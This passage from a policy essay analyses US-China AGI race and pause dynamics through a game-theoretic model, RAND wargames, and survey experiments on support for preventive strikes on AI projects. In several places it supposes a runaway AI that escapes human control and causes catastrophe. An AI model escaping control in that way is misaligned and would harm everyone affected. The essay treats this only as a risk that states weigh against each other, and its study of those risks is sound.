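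They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and that pausing carries none. A simplified calculation shows why the severity of the catastrophe matters so much. Suppose a country is sure to win if it races and sure to lose if it pauses. A safe victory is worth 1, defeat is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C. If a catastrophe is as bad as a safe victory is good (C = 1), racing is worth 0.7. If it is six times as bad, racing is worth −0.05, and the country should pause and accept defeat.

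In the full model, both countries race if they fear losing to each other more than they fear disaster, and both pause if they fear disaster enough. Between these extremes, a mutual pause may be possible if each trusts the other. Under some conditions, the leader pauses because it has a good chance of winning anyway, while the laggard races because it has a chance to overtake. An American pause would not necessarily persuade China to pause too, and Beijing might see it as an opportunity.

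A race is most likely when the two countries are nearly level, because a little carelessness could then decide the winner. Proposals to keep American and Chinese AI roughly equal might calm the fear that one country will dominate, but they could also lead both to take more risks.

A pause is easier when the winner would gain less. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because neither country can be confident that racing would bring victory. A convincing breakthrough could remove that uncertainty and make a pause less likely, unless it also frightened leaders.

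Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control of AI is growing. They cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But national leaders decide whether to race, and Trump has called the threat to humanity a hoax. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The mathematics does not depend on their motives, but the claim that opinion is moving towards a pause calls for more caution.

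Like the game about speed, the moratorium model leaves out attacks, and including them could change its most hopeful result. Suppose Beijing thought a runaway AI would be six times as bad as an American victory would be good for America. Pausing would then be China's better choice in the model, but it would not protect China if the United States continued. China's fear of a runaway AI would therefore also give it a stronger reason to sabotage the American project.

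### Officials in an invented crisis

Game theorists have to assume how much leaders fear defeat or disaster. An exercise can reveal something about what real people fear, although they are responding to imaginary events. Girven, who works on RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, reports that the team ran 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Together they spent more than 1,400 hours in the exercises, which implies about 13 players per session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

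The scenario that bears most directly on a rival's lead is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Participants played senior American officials advising the president. Predd and colleagues first gave them intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second part, a leading American AI company said its system had passed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

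The participants had to judge whether to believe either claim. Many wanted the government to get better at making its own assessments of AI in the United States and abroad. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies, and discussed giving those companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Participants disagreed about what China would gain by reaching AGI first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage called for a more aggressive response, and some of their proposals would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Participants' beliefs about this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while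 those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

Everyone in the exercise saw the same facts, so the participants' different conclusions must have come largely from what they already believed. This is some evidence that a government's threshold depends on which officials are deciding as well as on the intelligence they receive. But the exercise cannot show that belief in a first-mover advantage caused the more aggressive advice, because a participant who already distrusted China might have been inclined both to expect the worst from Chinese AGI and to favour strong action. RAND could test whether the belief matters by telling a randomly chosen half of the groups that the advantage would last and the other half that it would soon disappear.

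The scenario also made the decision easier in one respect by telling participants China's budget and deadline. In 1964, by contrast, American officials misjudged when China would conduct its nuclear test, even though they had photographs of the test site. The scenario's fictional budget of $200 billion is also less than American private investors put into AI in 2025, so a planner in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the United States had already begun a moonshot of its own.

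RAND has used the same method for crises that do not centre on a rival's lead. For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten sessions with 119 participants on a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France play members of a cabinet, fifteen to twenty at a time. These exercises can help governments prepare for accidents and misuse, where the United States, China and Europe share interests, but they provide little evidence about when one power would attack another.

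### Games about preventive attack

RAND's game Breakwater deals directly with preventive attack. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (RAND, 2026) explains that the United States or China might use cyberattacks or military force against parts of the other's AI industry, either to gain a lead or to stop its rival from reaching AGI first. The game's designers want to know when players would do this and what makes the competition more or less stable. They are also studying how beliefs about the future of AI, the main source of disagreement in Two Moonshots, affect the risks players will take.

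The findings from Breakwater are, as RAND says, initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. A game at this stage can reveal possibilities that planners have overlooked, but it cannot measure how likely an attack is. If teams sabotaged each other in three plays out of ten, that would not mean the United States and China had a 30 percent chance of doing so, because different players or slightly different rules could produce a different result.

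Players may also attack too readily because nobody will die and the game is more interesting if something happens. Evidence from earlier games is mixed. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2018) examined records of American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This suggests that serious players do not treat every imaginary war lightly. But sabotaging a training run is a much smaller step than using a nuclear weapon, so players may be less reluctant to do it.

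A second RAND game, Tsunami, covers a longer period. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes players acting as national leaders who have to bring AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. In that setting, a country could reach AGI first and then struggle to use it, an important possibility that a game about a short crisis leaves out.

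Designers can also decide a country's threshold before play begins. In *Reflections from an AI Futures TTX*, a participant describes a game in which the Chinese side was competent, worried about human extinction, and considered American dominance in AI unacceptable. Such a game may help people think about what China could do if it reached that conclusion, but it is not evidence that China would reach it, because the designers wrote the conclusion into the instructions.

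American agencies would face the same choice in the rehearsals that CNAS recommends. If planners decide in advance that Beijing will tolerate a cyberattack, officials will come away believing that cyberattacks are safe. Officials would learn more from playing the scenario several times with different instructions for whoever plays China, including one version in which Beijing treats the attack as the start of a war.

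The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used a trained AI agent to play China in the cyber conflict wargame behind *Red Kraken*. CSIS thought the agent imitated China effectively and suggests building others to represent Iran, Russia and North Korea. Researchers could run a game hundreds of times with such an agent, changing one detail at a time, such as how much warning each side has. But an agent can learn only from the material its developers have, and China's leaders do not publish their private arguments about when to use force. An American team might find the agent convincing because it behaved as Americans expect China to behave.

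### Public support for a strike

In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (2013) surveyed 762 people in Britain and 1,273 in the United States to measure support for preventive attack. Respondents read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, would have its first bomb within six months and had refused to stop. They said whether they would support an attack on its nuclear sites. Tomz and Weeks randomly varied whether the country was described as a democracy.

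| Share supporting an attack | Target is not a democracy | Target is a democracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 34% | 21% | 13 points |
| United States | 53% | 42% | 11 points |

Each difference could plausibly be about six points larger or smaller. Because people read a randomly assigned description, the target's form of government must have caused the difference. The exercises with officials cannot establish this. Respondents considered a democracy less threatening and thought it more wrong to attack one, but they did not expect such an attack to be much more costly or more likely to fail.

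The results suggest that an American president would find it easier to win support for striking a Chinese AI project than a similar one in a democracy. They also agree with the historical finding that governments are more likely to consider attacking an autocracy's nuclear programme. Mark Bell and Kai Quek ran a related experiment in China for *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2018) and found that the public there was also less willing to use force against democracies. Chinese citizens might therefore be more reluctant to support an attack on an American AI project than on an equally threatening one in an autocracy.

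Applying the survey's levels of support to AI would be a mistake. The target in the survey did not yet have a nuclear weapon, whereas the United States and China both have many and could retaliate with them. Respondents also knew that the bomb was six months away, while a president considering a strike on a data centre would probably hear conflicting estimates of the time left. People might be more willing to damage a computer than to bomb a nuclear plant, or less willing to start a war over something that sounds like science fiction. The polls that Roussel and colleagues cite do not settle this, because they measured support for a pause in AI development, not for attacking a country that refuses to pause.

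An experiment on AI could use the same method. Researchers might tell one group that a rival was six months ahead and another that it was three years ahead, then vary whether the rival could find nuclear submarines and whether it was likely to retaliate. They could also compare a secret cyberattack with a missile strike. Such a survey would show which facts change people's minds, although the answers would depend on facts that a government might not have in a real crisis.

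Public opinion matters only if leaders pay attention to it. Tomz, Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2020) tested whether they do in *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies*. Current and former members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when they learned that the public supported it. This is good evidence about open attacks by democracies, but it matters less for covert sabotage, because voters cannot approve or punish an operation they do not know about.

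Another possible difficulty with surveys of the public is that ordinary people may think differently from officials. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared experiments that researchers had run on both groups and found that they usually responded to new information in similar ways. A survey of the public may therefore be a fair guide to which facts would alarm officials. It is a poorer guide to how many officials would support an attack, since officials may be more or less supportive to begin with and would have to answer for the result.

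### The missing Chinese officials

This research includes almost none of the people who would make China's decision. American researchers chose the payoffs in Root's game, participants in Two Moonshots advised an American president, and an AI agent represented Beijing in the CSIS game. Bell and Quek surveyed members of the public in China, who would not decide whether the Chinese military attacks a data centre.

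When Americans play China in an exercise, they may assume that its leaders share Silicon Valley's belief in AGI, and so make them too eager to attack. They may also underestimate how threatening Chinese leaders find American export controls. Retired Chinese officials and scholars could correct some of these errors by taking part in joint exercises, even if they could not speak for their government.

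Serving officials would have the same reasons as their leaders to hide their real views. A Chinese general who played honestly in an exercise, for example, might show American observers how far the United States could push before China responded.
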